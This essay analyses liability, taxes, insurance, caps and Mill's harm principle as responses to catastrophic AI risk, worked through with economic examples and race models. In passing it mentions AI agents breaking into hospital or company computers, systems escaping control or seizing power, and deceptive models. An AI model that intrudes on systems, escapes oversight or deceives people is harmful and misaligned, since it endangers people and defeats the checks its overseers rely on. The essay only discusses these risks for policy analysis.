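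As Ramakrishnan describes them, none of these measures would make a developer pay for a catastrophe it risked but did not cause. Most of them protect a chatbot's own users, whereas Weil's argument is mainly about strangers who never agreed to the risk. Another California law, Assembly Bill 316, is closer to his concerns. It stops defendants from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously, so a company whose agent broke into a hospital's computers could not use that defense.

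Some opponents of regulation would stop states from experimenting in this way. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier supported a federal moratorium on state AI rules, partly because he thought differing liability laws would slow innovation and burden small developers. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) answered that a moratorium threatened to remove emerging forms of accountability and put nothing in their place. The same objection applies to free-market writers who say existing law can handle AI if they support a moratorium, because negligence law in the United States is mostly state law.

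## Charging developers for risk before any harm

Weil's damages are owed only after an accident, so they do nothing about a system whose first serious failure kills everyone. A developer can be charged for that risk only beforehand. Under a Pigouvian tax, it would pay the government a sum equal to the expected harm. Required insurance would set money aside for victims, as would a bond that the developer deposits in advance and forfeits if it does damage. Soares's "apocalypse insurance" would pay the people in danger immediately, because nobody could collect after an extinction.

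### A yearly bill for endangering the world

A reader of Soares's essay tried to calculate what AI companies would owe for the risk they create. He used a 0.38 per cent chance that AI destroys the world by 2100, an estimate from a group of experienced forecasters, and valued the world at twenty years of its economic output. World output is roughly $100 trillion a year, so the world would be worth $2,000 trillion and the expected loss would be $7.6 trillion. The companies would together pay this in 77 equal yearly instalments of about $100 billion.

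The bill rises and falls in proportion to the probability:

| Chance of catastrophe by 2100 | Expected loss | Yearly bill for all AI companies | Yearly payment to each of 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $200 billion | $2.6 billion | $0.32 |
| 0.38% | $7.6 trillion | $99 billion | $12 |
| 10% | $200 trillion | $2.6 trillion | $325 |

For comparison, technology companies spend about $400 billion a year on AI infrastructure, according to projections cited in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026). The smallest bill would add almost nothing to their costs, the middle one would add about a quarter, and the largest would end the industry.

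The reader called his own valuation a vast underestimate because it includes what people produce but not the value of their lives. At the $10 million per life that American regulators use, eight billion lives are worth forty times as much as twenty years of output. Even a 0.01 per cent chance of catastrophe would then cost about $100 billion a year.

Equal instalments also make sense only if the danger is the same every year. If most of the danger comes when a company first trains a superintelligence, companies should pay most of the $7.6 trillion before that training run. Otherwise, companies that caused extinction after five years would have paid only about $500 billion.

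Under the same formula, anyone whose work had a 1 in 25 million chance of destroying the world would owe about $1 million a year. The reader was unsure whether this was fair or too close to Pascal's mugging.

### Agreeing on a price

Another reader objected that a contract can't depend on a probability that nobody can establish. Some statisticians treat probability as a degree of belief, which differs from person to person. Others treat it as a frequency, but there are no past extinctions of humanity to count. Soares suggested using prediction markets, where people bet money on future events and the odds reflect what they collectively expect. But nobody could collect on a winning bet that humanity will go extinct, so the odds in an ordinary market would probably be too low.

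People also value their lives differently. One reader said he would accept a 16 per cent chance of death for $1 million, but would refuse any sum if he already had $50 million. At $1 million each, the consent of eight billion people would cost $8,000 trillion, or eighty years of world output. Soares also left open whether developers owe anything for the future people who would never exist if humanity died out.

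A developer might try to pay with wealth it doesn't have yet. Soares himself suggested that companies could pay part of the charge with a share of their technology's future earnings. The reader who calculated the $100 billion thought this loophole made the plan almost worthless. If OpenAI planned to keep 10 per cent of the universe after building superintelligence and give humanity the rest, it could offer to keep only 9 per cent, and the extra 1 per cent would be worth far more than $100 billion. But nobody would receive anything today, and the company would still be endangering the world as much as before.

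But forbidding such offers could block a project that many people might want. The same reader imagined one with a 0.38 per cent chance of destroying the world and a 99 per cent chance of creating a permanent utopia, whose developer could not raise the cash. Soares had anticipated part of this problem. He doubted that the developer had the right to give away the future, and he asked whether a company should be able to borrow only against gains that would not happen without it. Those gains might be small if a safer rival would build the same technology a little later.

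Soares agreed that his proposal was underspecified, but said he was diagnosing a problem, not offering a finished policy. The diagnosis can be right even if nobody can calculate the charge, just as a person can owe damages before a court has set the amount. But a government can't use the diagnosis to decide whether to charge $2.6 billion or $2.6 trillion, and the companies' survival depends on that choice.

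### The AI taxes on offer

In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) count catastrophic risk among the costs that AI companies impose on others, but call its probability and expected harm "inherently speculative". They work out more detailed taxes for harms that are easier to measure, such as the strain data centres put on local water and electricity supplies.

American politicians have mostly focused on those harms and on sharing AI's profits. As Faivre and Cen describe the proposals, Senator Bernie Sanders would impose a one-time tax on large AI companies, paid in shares, to start a public wealth fund. Senator Mark Kelly's AI Horizon Fund would use contributions from technology firms to support workers and infrastructure. Senator Elizabeth Warren has called for an AI tax that takes data centres' energy use into account, and Virginia's legislature has approved a tax tied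 to the electricity they consume.

Academic proposals have similar aims. *Token Taxes* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a charge on the use of AI models to address falling tax revenue and living standards. In *Can Tax Policy Help Us Control Artificial Intelligence?*, Reuven Avi-Yonah (2025) proposes tax incentives to limit problems such as false answers and copyright infringement. None of these taxes rises with the chance that a system will kill people.

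Congress could tax computing power instead, since the most capable systems generally need the most computation to train. But two developers with equally large training runs would pay the same tax even if only one had spent $200 million on preventing its system from escaping. The tax would encourage developers to train smaller systems without encouraging them to make those systems safer. Congress could add a credit for safety measures, but officials would then have to decide which measures work, and Weil doubts that they know.

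Free-market organisations oppose even the simpler taxes. Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* warns that taxing computation could slow innovation and make America less competitive. The Tax Foundation opposes a special AI tax to protect workers because it thinks Congress should not assume that mass job losses are imminent. These are good objections to a tax meant to preserve jobs, but weaker ones to a tax on catastrophic risk, which would be partly meant to slow the most dangerous projects. Developers could still move abroad to avoid such a tax.

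Libertarians who argue from rights could also object that the money would go to the government rather than to the people endangered. Faivre and Cen point out that tax revenue doesn't go to those who bear the harm unless the law reserves it for them. A government that collected $100 billion a year from risky AI projects would also have a financial reason to let them continue.

### When a cap beats a tax

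A government could limit the amount of dangerous activity instead of taxing it. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman worked out which approach is better when officials don't know how much restraint will cost the companies.

Suppose the nth unit of computation in a training run is worth $(100 − n) million to developers and causes $4n million of expected harm to everyone else. Training should stop at 20 units, where the value and the expected harm of the last unit are both $80 million. If officials have the right numbers, they can achieve this either by capping training at 20 units or by taxing each unit at $80 million.

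Now suppose that every unit is worth $20 million more to developers than officials thought. The best stopping point is then 24 units. The cap stops developers at 20, which forgoes $40 million of net benefit. Under the tax they continue to 40 units, where the last unit causes $160 million of expected harm, and society loses $640 million. If every unit is instead worth $20 million less than officials thought, the best stopping point is 16 units, but the tax stops training altogether. The losses are again $40 million under the cap and $640 million under the tax.

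Weitzman's general result, slightly rearranged, is:

Δ = σ² × (B″ + C″) ÷ (2 × C″²)

Δ is the average advantage of the tax over the cap. The variance σ² measures officials' uncertainty about what each unit of restraint costs developers. C″ is the rate at which that cost rises with each unit, and B″, which is negative, is the rate at which each unit's benefit to everyone else changes. In the example, σ² is 400, C″ is 1 and B″ is −4, so Δ is −600 and the cap is better by $600 million on average. The tax is better when harm changes less steeply than developers' costs, and the cap is better when harm changes more steeply, because a small mistake about quantity then does a lot of damage.

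A tax suits climate change better than a limit on emissions. Greenhouse gases build up over many years, so one year's emissions hardly change the harm done by the next ton. Newell and Pizer's *Regulating Stock Externalities Under Uncertainty* finds that a tax produces several times the expected net benefit of a limit.

Limits might suit AI better than taxes. If systems are fairly safe below some level of ability and could seize control above it, harm rises very steeply at that level. Weitzman thought limits were often better for avoiding "very bad planning mistakes". In his example, an emergency rescue needs a certain number of aircraft, and too few may come if officials merely offer a price for flights. He also found that taxes do better when there are many independent producers, but only a few companies develop frontier AI, and they use similar methods.

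But his argument assumes a single tax rate. Kaplow and Shavell (2002), in *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation*, reply that the rate can rise with the harm. In the example, the government could charge $4 million for the first unit, $8 million for the second and so on. Developers would then stop at 24 units, and officials would not have to know what the units were worth to them. Kaplow and Shavell show that a tax equal to the expected harm at each level still beats a cap when the harm is uncertain. They point out that a cap is an extreme tax that charges nothing up to the limit and a prohibitive amount beyond it.

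When harm rises steeply with computation, a cap is better than a flat tax, but not better than a well-designed tax whose rate also rises. The rising tax should appeal to a classical liberal because it lets developers decide for themselves whether a project is worth its full cost. But officials would have to estimate the danger at every level of computation to set it, whereas a cap is a single number that companies can easily understand.

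The rising tax is harder to set when there are several developers. Kaplow and Shavell acknowledge that when many firms contribute to the same harm, each firm's correct rate depends on what the others do. A reader of *Data Taxation*, a proposal to slow AI progress by taxing training data, also pointed out that a thousand motorists do a thousand times the harm of one, whereas the first company to reach a new level of AI creates more danger than the companies that follow. On that view, the leader should pay much more than a rival that trains an equally large model a year later.

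### What insurers cover and exclude

Required insurance can work only if insurers are willing to sell it. For now, they mostly cover AI by accident. Trout and colleagues report that most of the risk from AI agents sits in older policies that never mention AI, so insurers haven't priced it and may not know how much of it they carry. (Trout works for a company that insures AI, so he has an interest in a larger market.)

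Insurers have begun to remove this cover. Since January 2026, standard wording has let American insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies, and several large insurers, including WR Berkley, have filed their own exclusions. A few specialists sell AI policies that cover risks such as false answers, leaked data and copyright infringement. These policies pay at most $50 million, a hundred-thousandth of the $5 trillion attack that Ball imagines.

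Trout and colleagues think insurance cover worth billions is possible by 2030. But they advise insurers to exclude, for now, losses caused by failures in the underlying models. Three companies supply more than 80 per cent of the models that businesses use, so one defect could produce thousands of claims at once.

The low coverage limits are weak evidence about the chance of extinction. An insurer may refuse a risk because it can't calculate the odds or because too many customers might claim at once, even if the danger is small. The limits do show that a law requiring $1 trillion of cover today would ban frontier AI in practice.

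Trout and colleagues suggest that frontier developers insure against catastrophes by forming a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. Nuclear plant operators have one, and they press each other to operate safely because they share the losses. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that an AI mutual could borrow engineers from the developers, and that the largest developers could afford its high premiums. It also recommends protecting the insurer's solvency against industry pressure to charge too little. Yet a mutual of a few companies could not spread losses as Soares's hundred people could, since a single disaster could bankrupt all its members.

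Investors could add money by buying catastrophe bonds, which earn them interest but lose them their capital if a specified disaster happens. The bonds' price would give outsiders an estimate of the danger. Trout and colleagues caution that investors would know far less than the developers, and that these bonds supply only about 0.5 per cent of cyber insurance cover.

Requiring the developer to post a bond would be simpler. If it had to deposit $10 billion before deploying a model and could otherwise earn 5 per cent on the money, the requirement would cost it $500 million a year. Victims could collect from the deposit even if the developer went bankrupt, but only up to $10 billion. The requirement would also shut out a start-up worth $50 million, even if its model were harmless.

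Trout and colleagues expect the government will have to cover losses too large for private money. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers stopped covering terrorism, which grounded airlines and halted large building projects until the federal government stepped in. Since voters will demand a rescue after any great disaster, taxpayers already insure AI developers for free. A classical liberal could support compulsory premiums to end that subsidy. But if Congress guaranteed the largest losses and charged developers too little for the guarantee, it would write the subsidy into law instead of ending it.

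## Whether AI risk is an externality or a public-goods problem

The case for lawsuits, taxes and compulsory insurance for AI rests on the claim that developers put other people at risk without paying for it. Weil calls such uncompensated risk the core policy problem of frontier AI. Classical liberals have good reason to test the claim because, as Friedman complained, people have used neighbourhood effects (his term for externalities) to excuse almost every intervention they wanted.

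### Harm and competition

Economists treat the harm as a market failure when an AI system shuts down a hospital, but not when one puts a translator out of work, even though both hurt people who never agreed to it.

Suppose the translator earned $50,000 a year, an AI system now does her work for $5,000, and she takes another job that pays $35,000. She loses $15,000 a year, but her former customers save $45,000, for a net gain of $30,000. Economists call her loss a *pecuniary externality* because it reaches her only through prices. If the AI company had to compensate her, then by the same rule every business would owe damages to the competitors it outsold. By contrast, when a hospital's computers fail, patients may die, and there is no matching gain.

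Writers on AI policy often group job losses with catastrophic harms. Faivre and Cen list the displacement of workers and artists alongside systemic risk among the costs that AI shifts onto others. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) groups people who lose their jobs to automation with the victims of a major AI disaster. A classical liberal can accept the externality argument for disasters but reject it for job losses, because nobody has a right to keep his customers.

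Losses through prices can still matter when people can't insure against them, and few workers can insure against the disappearance of their whole trade. An illustrator may also have a property-rights complaint if the company copied her drawings without permission. The usual reasoning assumes that the winners are people. If AI systems outbid humanity for land and energy, as one of Soares's critics feared, and their gains don't count, nothing offsets the human losses.

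Catastrophic harm passes the test much more easily. People who die when an attack shuts down a power grid may never have dealt with the developer, and if the damage is as large as in Ball's $5 trillion example, the survivors can't collect what they are owed. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* adds that future generations can't penalise a company for the harm it does them.

### Developers who would die too

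Some people argue that AI developers already face the consequences of the risk they take, because they can't escape human extinction the way the owner of a smoky factory can avoid its smoke by living upwind.

They bear only part of it. Let p be the chance of extinction, L the loss to everyone, s the share of that loss the developer takes into account, and G his gain from going ahead. He goes ahead if G is greater than p × s × L, so the highest risk he will accept is

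p = G ÷ (s × L)

Someone who stood to gain the same amount but counted the whole loss would accept a risk of only G ÷ L, so the developer tolerates 1/s times as much.

Suppose an AI developer values his life and fortune at $100 billion. At $10 million each, the lives of eight billion people are worth $80,000 trillion, so s, the share of the total loss that he counts, is about 1 in 800,000. To gain $10 billion, he would accept up to a 10 per cent chance of extinction, whereas someone who counted everybody's loss would accept at most 1 in 8 million. If he also values each stranger's life at $10,000, s rises to about 1 in 1,000, but he would still accept a risk of 1 in 8,000.

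But the objection holds for very large risks. If this developer thought extinction was more likely than not, $10 billion would not tempt him. So if Yudkowsky is right about the odds, companies can't be continuing mainly out of selfishness. They must disagree with him about the danger or expect a rival to build superintelligence anyway. A tax would correct a developer's mistaken estimate only if officials had a better one.

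### Benefits that developers don't keep

Opponents of regulation can reply that AI's benefits are external too. The economist William Nordhaus, in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), estimated that American innovators kept about 2.2 per cent of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Most of the rest went to consumers. If AI is similar, taxing only its dangers could leave the world with too little AI.

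Let B be the total benefit of an AI system and k the share that its developer keeps. The benefit to others is (1 − k) × B and the expected harm to others is (1 − s) × p × L. The project deserves a subsidy if the benefit to others is larger and a tax if the harm is larger.

For example, a system worth $10 trillion would bring its developer $220 billion and everyone else $9.78 trillion. With L at $80,000 trillion, the benefit to others equals the expected harm to them when the chance of extinction is about 1 in 8,200. A chance of 1 in 100,000 would justify a subsidy of about $9 trillion, while a chance of 1 in 1,000 would justify a tax of about $70 trillion. So people who agree on all the economics can still disagree about whether to subsidise a developer or tax it out of business, because they estimate the risk differently.

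A subsidy may also waste money. In *Externality* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and William Craig Stubblebine pointed out that some external effects give no reason to change what people already do. If the system costs $50 billion to build, the developer will build it for the $220 billion, and the public will get its $9.78 trillion without paying a subsidy.

Even if his project deserves encouragement, he may take too little care. Suppose he could spend $1 billion to lower the chance of extinction by one in a million. That reduction is worth $80 billion to humanity, but with s at 1 in 800,000 it is worth only $100,000 to him, so he won't do it. A subsidy for the whole project would not change his mind unless it required the precaution. This is a good reason to reward benefits and charge for dangers separately, as Weil proposes.

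### How much risk would growth justify?

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much extinction risk humanity should accept in exchange for faster growth. He imagines a planner who counts everyone's gains and losses. In his first model, AI raises economic growth to 10 per cent a year, but each year that people use it, there is some chance that it kills everyone.

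Jones estimates that a year of life is worth about $250,000 to an average American, roughly six times what that person consumes in a year. A 1 per cent risk of death is therefore as bad as losing 6 per cent of a year's consumption. That is less than the 10 per cent gain, so the planner uses the AI. At a 2 per cent risk the loss is 12 per cent, and the planner shuts the AI down immediately. Jones says the two risk figures are "completely made up", but they show that a difference of one percentage point can change the decision.

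At the 1 per cent risk, the planner stops running the AI once people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten times their consumption. The timing depends on γ, which measures how quickly the benefit of extra consumption falls as people get richer. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, and the planner runs the AI for 40 years. People become 55 times richer, with a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, consumption can raise well-being only up to a limit, and the planner stops after four and a half years, with people 57 per cent richer and a 4 per cent chance of extinction.

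Jones's second model has a single gamble at the start. These are the highest chances of extinction that the planner would accept:

| γ | Growth of 10% a year instead of 2% | Infinite consumption at once | Growth of 10% and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Even infinite wealth justifies little risk if γ is 2 or 3, but medicine that doubled life expectancy from 100 years to 200 would justify a great deal of risk. Jones explains that longer lives and extinction are "in the same units" because each person cares about his own chance of dying, whether from cancer or from AI. He acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse than the same number of separate deaths, which would lower the acceptable risk.

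All these limits are far above the 1 in 8,200 in the earlier example because Jones's AI is worth far more than $10 trillion. A classical liberal who accepts them can't condemn a developer merely for creating some risk of extinction.

But the table also strengthens the case that the risk is an externality. People can decide for themselves whether to use most dangerous products, but whoever decides how much AI risk to take decides for everyone. A developer whose own γ is near 1 might accept a 30 per cent risk on behalf of billions of people who would refuse a 2 per cent risk. A ban might equally impose the caution of rich countries on poor ones, since Jones notes that poor people would accept more risk than rich people because extra consumption is worth more to them.

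Even if AI is worth the risk, it may be worth spending money to reduce that risk. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) uses the same value of $10 million per life. At that value, avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of American output per head. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Americans gave up about 4 per cent of a year's output to reduce a risk of death of about 0.3 per cent.

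In his main example, AI has a 1 per cent chance of causing extinction after ten years. Safety spending could eliminate at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's output would eliminate half of the avoidable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of output each year for the decade. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best amount averaged 8.1 per cent. In a third of them it was zero, because the danger was tiny or the spending achieved little. These calculations give no weight to future generations.

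The weakest part of Jones's calculation is how much the spending would reduce the danger. One per cent of American output is more than $310 billion a year, and nobody knows what safety research on that scale would achieve. But Jones makes a strong case that people should want more spent on safety even if they care only about themselves.

### Safety research and mutual restraint

People can want safety and still not pay for it, like the households below the dam. Each American's share of the $310 billion would be about $900, and withholding it would not noticeably change his chance of survival.

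AI safety is partly a public good, but whether people call the problem an externality or a public good affects who pays. If the residents of a valley have a right not to be flooded, the owner of the dam above them must pay for its repairs; otherwise, the residents must raise the money themselves. Someone who describes all AI safety as a public good may end up asking taxpayers to pay developers to stop endangering them.

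Research that every developer can use is more clearly a public good. Suppose a company discovers how to detect deception in AI models. If it publishes the method, its rivals benefit without sharing the cost. It could sell the method instead, but any rival that refused to buy it would still endanger everyone, including the seller. Even a perfect tax on each company's own risk would not fully reward this company for making other companies' systems safer.

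Weil recommends prizes, subsidies and direct government funding for this research. These measures would not restrict what anyone may build, and they resemble the public works that Adam Smith assigned to the state. Defenders of a minimal state would still object to the taxes. Jones suggests taxing the chips that AI companies use and spending the revenue on safety research, so that at least the companies creating the danger would fund the research.

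Restraint is another public good that developers have reason to undersupply. If every developer slowed down, all would be safer, but each could gain by continuing while the others waited. Jones calls this "a classic prisoner's dilemma" in an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the problem as a race between teams to build the first very powerful AI, in which precautions slow a team down. Suppose there are two teams, and each can make its AI one percentage point more likely to be safe by giving up one point of speed. The leader starts 20 points ahead. If each team thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster, the follower will abandon every precaution to try to win. The leader can then give up only 20 points of speed without falling behind, which leaves an 80 per cent chance of disaster.

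If each team considers a rival's safe victory half as good as its own, the leader can take 40 points of precautions. The follower could overtake it by cutting its own safety to just under 20 per cent, but would gain nothing, because it values a 40 per cent chance of the leader's safe victory as much as a 20 per cent chance of its own. If a rival's safe victory is at least 80 per cent as good as winning, the leader can make its system completely safe. The danger therefore depends heavily on how much the teams dislike one another, and governments racing for military dominance might dislike one another more than companies do.

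*Racing to the Precipice* also finds that extra teams can increase the danger, and that teams take more risk when they know more about each other. The second finding complicates plans that rely on openness between rivals. Although a team that knows it has a comfortable lead can relax, one that knows a competitor is close behind has a reason to cut corners.

Racing also weakens the argument that developers will be careful because they would die too. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two rivals who would both suffer if either one's AI failed. Suppose that deploying a system costs $80 billion, that it has an 80 per cent chance of being safe, and that a disaster would cost each rival $1 trillion. A developer with no rival would deploy only if the prize were worth more than $350 billion. Counting both companies' losses would raise that threshold to $600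 billion.

In the race, however, each company deploys once the prize exceeds $100 billion. It expects its rival to deploy if it waits, so it faces the same one-in-five chance of disaster either way and ignores that chance when deciding. That threshold would still be $100 billion even if a disaster cost each company $10 trillion.

A developer that trusts itself more than its rival is even more eager to deploy. If it thinks its rival's system has only a 70 per cent chance of being safe, going first avoids an expected loss of $100 billion. That exceeds the $80 billion cost, so it would deploy even if the prize were worthless. Jones describes developers reasoning this way, each telling itself that "maybe I'm safer than the other people".

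These results depend on the assumption that the rival will deploy regardless. If waiting made the rival wait too, the fear of disaster would again be a reason to wait. Tan acknowledges that Abraham, Kavner and Moon modelled the choice before a race begins and found that mutual restraint could last if the harm from a disaster exceeded the benefit of being first. He thinks this no longer applies once the race is under way. But Anthropic held back Mythos while it had rivals, so competition does not always force real companies to deploy the way it does in his model.

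Of Tan's remedies, sharing the prize is the most attractive to a classical liberal. In the example, if the companies bound themselves to give the loser about 42 per cent of the prize, neither would deploy until the prize reached $600 billion. They could agree to this by contract, although competition law might forbid it and a court or treaty would have to enforce it.

### Bargaining with eight billion people

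Classical liberals often respond to externalities with an argument from the economist Ronald Coase. In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), he imagined a rancher whose cattle trample a neighbouring farmer's crops. Suppose the damage is $1,000 and a fence costs $600. If the rancher is liable, he builds the fence. If he isn't, the farmer pays for it. As long as the two can bargain easily, the fence gets built either way, without a tax or a regulator.

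They can bargain because there are only two of them. If people have a right not to be endangered by AI, any of eight billion people could veto a developer's project, as under Soares's payment scheme. If developers have the right to proceed, everyone else must raise the money to pay them to stop. Each person will wait for others to contribute, and any payment would encourage new companies to start dangerous projects in the hope of being paid too. People who aren't born yet can't bargain under either rule.

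Coase also argued that both parties usually contribute to a harm. When a rancher's cattle trample a farmer's crops, for example, the farmer could have planted them elsewhere. This matters for AI misuse, because hospitals may be able to secure their computers more cheaply than developers can stop every customer from using AI to attack them. In that case, putting the whole burden on developers would be wasteful. The argument matters much less for extinction, because the victims could not move out of harm's way.

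Coase thought government regulation might improve matters when bargaining failed, especially when a nuisance like smoke affected many people. But he also thought that regulation had its own costs and that doing nothing was sometimes better.

Buchanan took the doubt further in *Politics, Policy, and the Pigovian Margins* (1962). He objected to comparing selfish businessmen with officials who supposedly care only about the public. Voters and politicians also impose losses on others that they don't bear themselves. The formula for s therefore applies to officials too. A president who orders a dangerous military AI project counts his own life among the possible losses, just as a developer does, but he may count few of the eight billion others. A legislator who bans a useful system loses almost none of the value of the cures it might have produced.

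In *Information and Efficiency* (1969), the economist Harold Demsetz criticized the "nirvana approach", his name for the mistake of comparing a flawed real market with a perfect government. He argued for comparing arrangements that could actually exist. For AI, that means comparing the present race with a tax set by officials who don't know the odds of disaster, or with a treaty that some governments may break. Opponents of intervention have to make the same comparison, so they can't defend the race by describing a market in which developers pay for the risks they take.

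## Mill's harm principle and restraint before harm is done

AI developers may put other people at risk without paying for it, but that doesn't settle whether the state may use force against them before anyone gets hurt. The best-known liberal rule about force comes from John Stuart Mill, who wrote in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may compel someone only "to prevent harm to others". Other people may argue or plead with someone who harms only himself, but they may not force him to stop.

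Mill thought preventing harm to others was necessary to justify force, but not always sufficient. Someone who wins a job in an overcrowded profession hurts the losing candidates, but Mill thought society should interfere only if he used force, fraud or treachery. By the same reasoning, a translator's loss of customers to an AI system would not by itself justify intervention. But Mill lists "probability of damage" alongside damage itself, so the state can act before anyone is harmed.

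The principle gives businesses little protection of their own. Mill called trade "a social act", which society has the authority to control. He favoured free trade because controls on producers usually fail, and he said this argument was separate from his principle of liberty. He thought a law that makes a product hard to obtain infringes the buyer's liberty, not the seller's. So OpenAI could not defend its own business by appealing to the harm principle. It would have to argue that regulation would deprive millions of lawful users of something useful or, as free-market organisations often argue, that regulation would fail. Researchers who want to publish algorithms have a stronger claim, because Mill defended free discussion on separate grounds.

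### What makes a risk definite

Mill comes closest to a test for risk in the fourth chapter of *On Liberty*. He says that when there is "a definite damage, or a definite risk of damage" to an individual or the public, the case is a matter of morality or law, not liberty. He doesn't define "definite" or set a numerical threshold.

Mill says nobody should be punished simply for being drunk, but a policeman should be punished for being drunk on duty. Even if nobody suffers during his shift, the policeman has broken a specific duty to the public. Mill contrasts this with "merely contingent" injury, which breaks no such duty and causes no perceptible hurt to any identifiable person except the one who acts. A man who ruins his health and so contributes less to society does this kind of injury. Mill thinks society can tolerate it for the sake of freedom.

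On this reading, a risk is definite if it identifiably falls on other people or breaches a duty to them. A serious chance that an AI system will kill the public would qualify, even if that chance were well below 50%.

The first reading of "definite" fits the passage better than the alternative, "well established", because Mill is separating harm to others from harm to oneself, not strong evidence from weak. A sceptic could still object that everyone knows from experience what drunken policemen do, while no AI system has killed thousands of people. That objection matters at the next step, because once someone's conduct harms the interests of others, Mill says only that society has jurisdiction and that whether interference would promote the general welfare "becomes open to discussion". If the evidence of danger is weak, that discussion could go against intervention.

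Mill also allowed restraint based on a person's own record. If a court had convicted someone of violence while drunk, the law could penalise him for getting drunk again, even if he hurt nobody the second time. A similar rule for AI might put special restrictions on a developer whose agents had already broken into another company's systems, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face. This should appeal to classical liberals because it spares developers with clean records. However, Mill's drunkard had been tried, so the developer should presumably get a hearing too. The rule also offers no protection against a first offence, which is a serious limitation if that offence could kill everyone.

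### The man on the bridge

In his last chapter, Mill counts precautions against crime among the undisputed functions of government, and he thinks officials should guard against accidents as well. Yet he considers prevention "far more liable to be abused" than punishment, because almost any legitimate activity can fairly be said to make some crime easier. General-purpose AI is an extreme case, because a system that helps people with nearly everything will help with nearly every crime, so an official who wants to control it can always cite a reason.

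Mill argues that officials and private citizens alike may step in when they see someone "evidently preparing to commit a crime". This would justify stopping a customer who asks an AI model how to spread a deadly virus, but not restraining the model's developer, who intends no crime. The case for restraining the developer has to rest on preventing accidents or on taking precautions against customers' crimes.

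Mill's example of an accident is a man about to cross a bridge known to be unsafe. If there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may seize him and turn him back. This doesn't really infringe his liberty, because liberty means doing what one desires and he doesn't desire to fall into the river. But if the bridge is dangerous but might not collapse, others should warn him and let him decide. Mill makes exceptions for children and for people too delirious, excited or distracted to think properly.

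Mill's bridge example does not require the state to wait until disaster is certain before stopping AI developers. Mill would let a man cross a bridge that might collapse because the man risks only his own life, and nobody else can judge whether his reason for crossing is good enough. If he were driving a coach with forty sleeping passengers, his reason might be good enough for him, but it couldn't settle the matter for them. A developer whose system might kill everyone is in the driver's position.

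The original example applies to people who use AI at their own risk. If an adult wants to follow a chatbot's investment advice, Mill would have someone warn him and then leave him alone. His exceptions for children and disturbed people would cover some of the cases behind recent lawsuits over chatbots and self-harm.

### Poisons, labels and registers

The closest parallel to AI misuse in *On Liberty* is the sale of poisons. If people used poison only for murder, Mill says, the state would be right to ban its manufacture and sale. But people also want it for innocent and useful purposes, and a ban would stop them too. He therefore considers milder measures, each of which has a rough counterpart for AI:

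| Measure for poisons | Mill's view | Rough counterpart for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on making and selling | Right only if murder were the sole use | Ban on training or releasing a model |
| Doctor's certificate for every purchase | Too great a burden on lawful buyers | Official approval for every user |
| Warning label | Acceptable | Publishing a model's dangerous abilities |
| Register of buyers, quantities and purposes | Acceptable | Checking customers' identities and keeping records |

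Mill accepts a warning label on poisons because no buyer can wish not to know that a substance is poisonous. A register of sales would record the time, the buyer's name and address, the exact quantity and the stated purpose. If the buyer had no prescription, the law might also require a witness. Mill borrows Jeremy Bentham's term "preappointed evidence" for such records, which are created in advance in case of a later dispute, like the signatures on a contract. A register would hardly obstruct an honest buyer, but a poisoner who had signed it would find it much harder to escape detection.

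A model with mostly lawful uses resembles a poison in this respect, so Mill's reasoning supports disclosure and customer records more readily than a ban. Some of the AI laws of 2025 and 2026 require disclosure. The records would need limits, because a log of someone's conversations with an AI may contain much of what he has been thinking about, whereas a chemist's register lists a few purchases. Developers could keep detailed records only for the abilities that might help someone kill.

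AI also permits stronger measures than arsenic does, because its dangerous uses are easier to separate from its lawful ones. A developer can train a model to refuse questions about making pathogens and still answer questions about tax, whereas a chemist can't sell arsenic that kills rats but is harmless to people. Restricting the dangerous use therefore burdens lawful users less than it did in Mill's example. The separation is imperfect, because some abilities help both attackers and defenders, and users can often remove an open model's refusals.

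Mill accepted some licensing. He would let only people of known or vouched-for respectability sell alcohol for drinking on the premises, and would withdraw the licence if breaches of the peace kept occurring because the landlord connived at them or could not prevent them. He opposed limiting the number of pubs to make drink harder to get, because that treated working people like children. By analogy, he might accept a licence that AI developers lost after repeated security failures. His objection to treating adults like children would not apply to a limit on AI development meant to protect strangers.

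Mill thought that taxing drink solely to discourage drinking differed from prohibition only in degree, since the tax is a ban for anyone who can't afford it. A tax on dangerous AI would likewise shut out some developers. But it has a better justification than the tax on drink, because it would charge developers for endangering other people.

### When one buyer could kill millions

Mill's register of poison sales deters murderers by making their punishment more likely. Some will still go uncaught, and how much that matters depends on how many people each one can kill.

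Suppose a million people a year buy a poison for lawful purposes, and each would pay $100 rather than go without it. A ban would cost them $100 million a year. Suppose also that one would-be murderer a year tries to buy it, and that a register would deter nine in ten of them. If each life is valued at $10 million, the deaths that the register fails to prevent outweigh the cost of a ban only if each murderer would kill more than 100 people. An ordinary poisoner kills far fewer, so the register is better.

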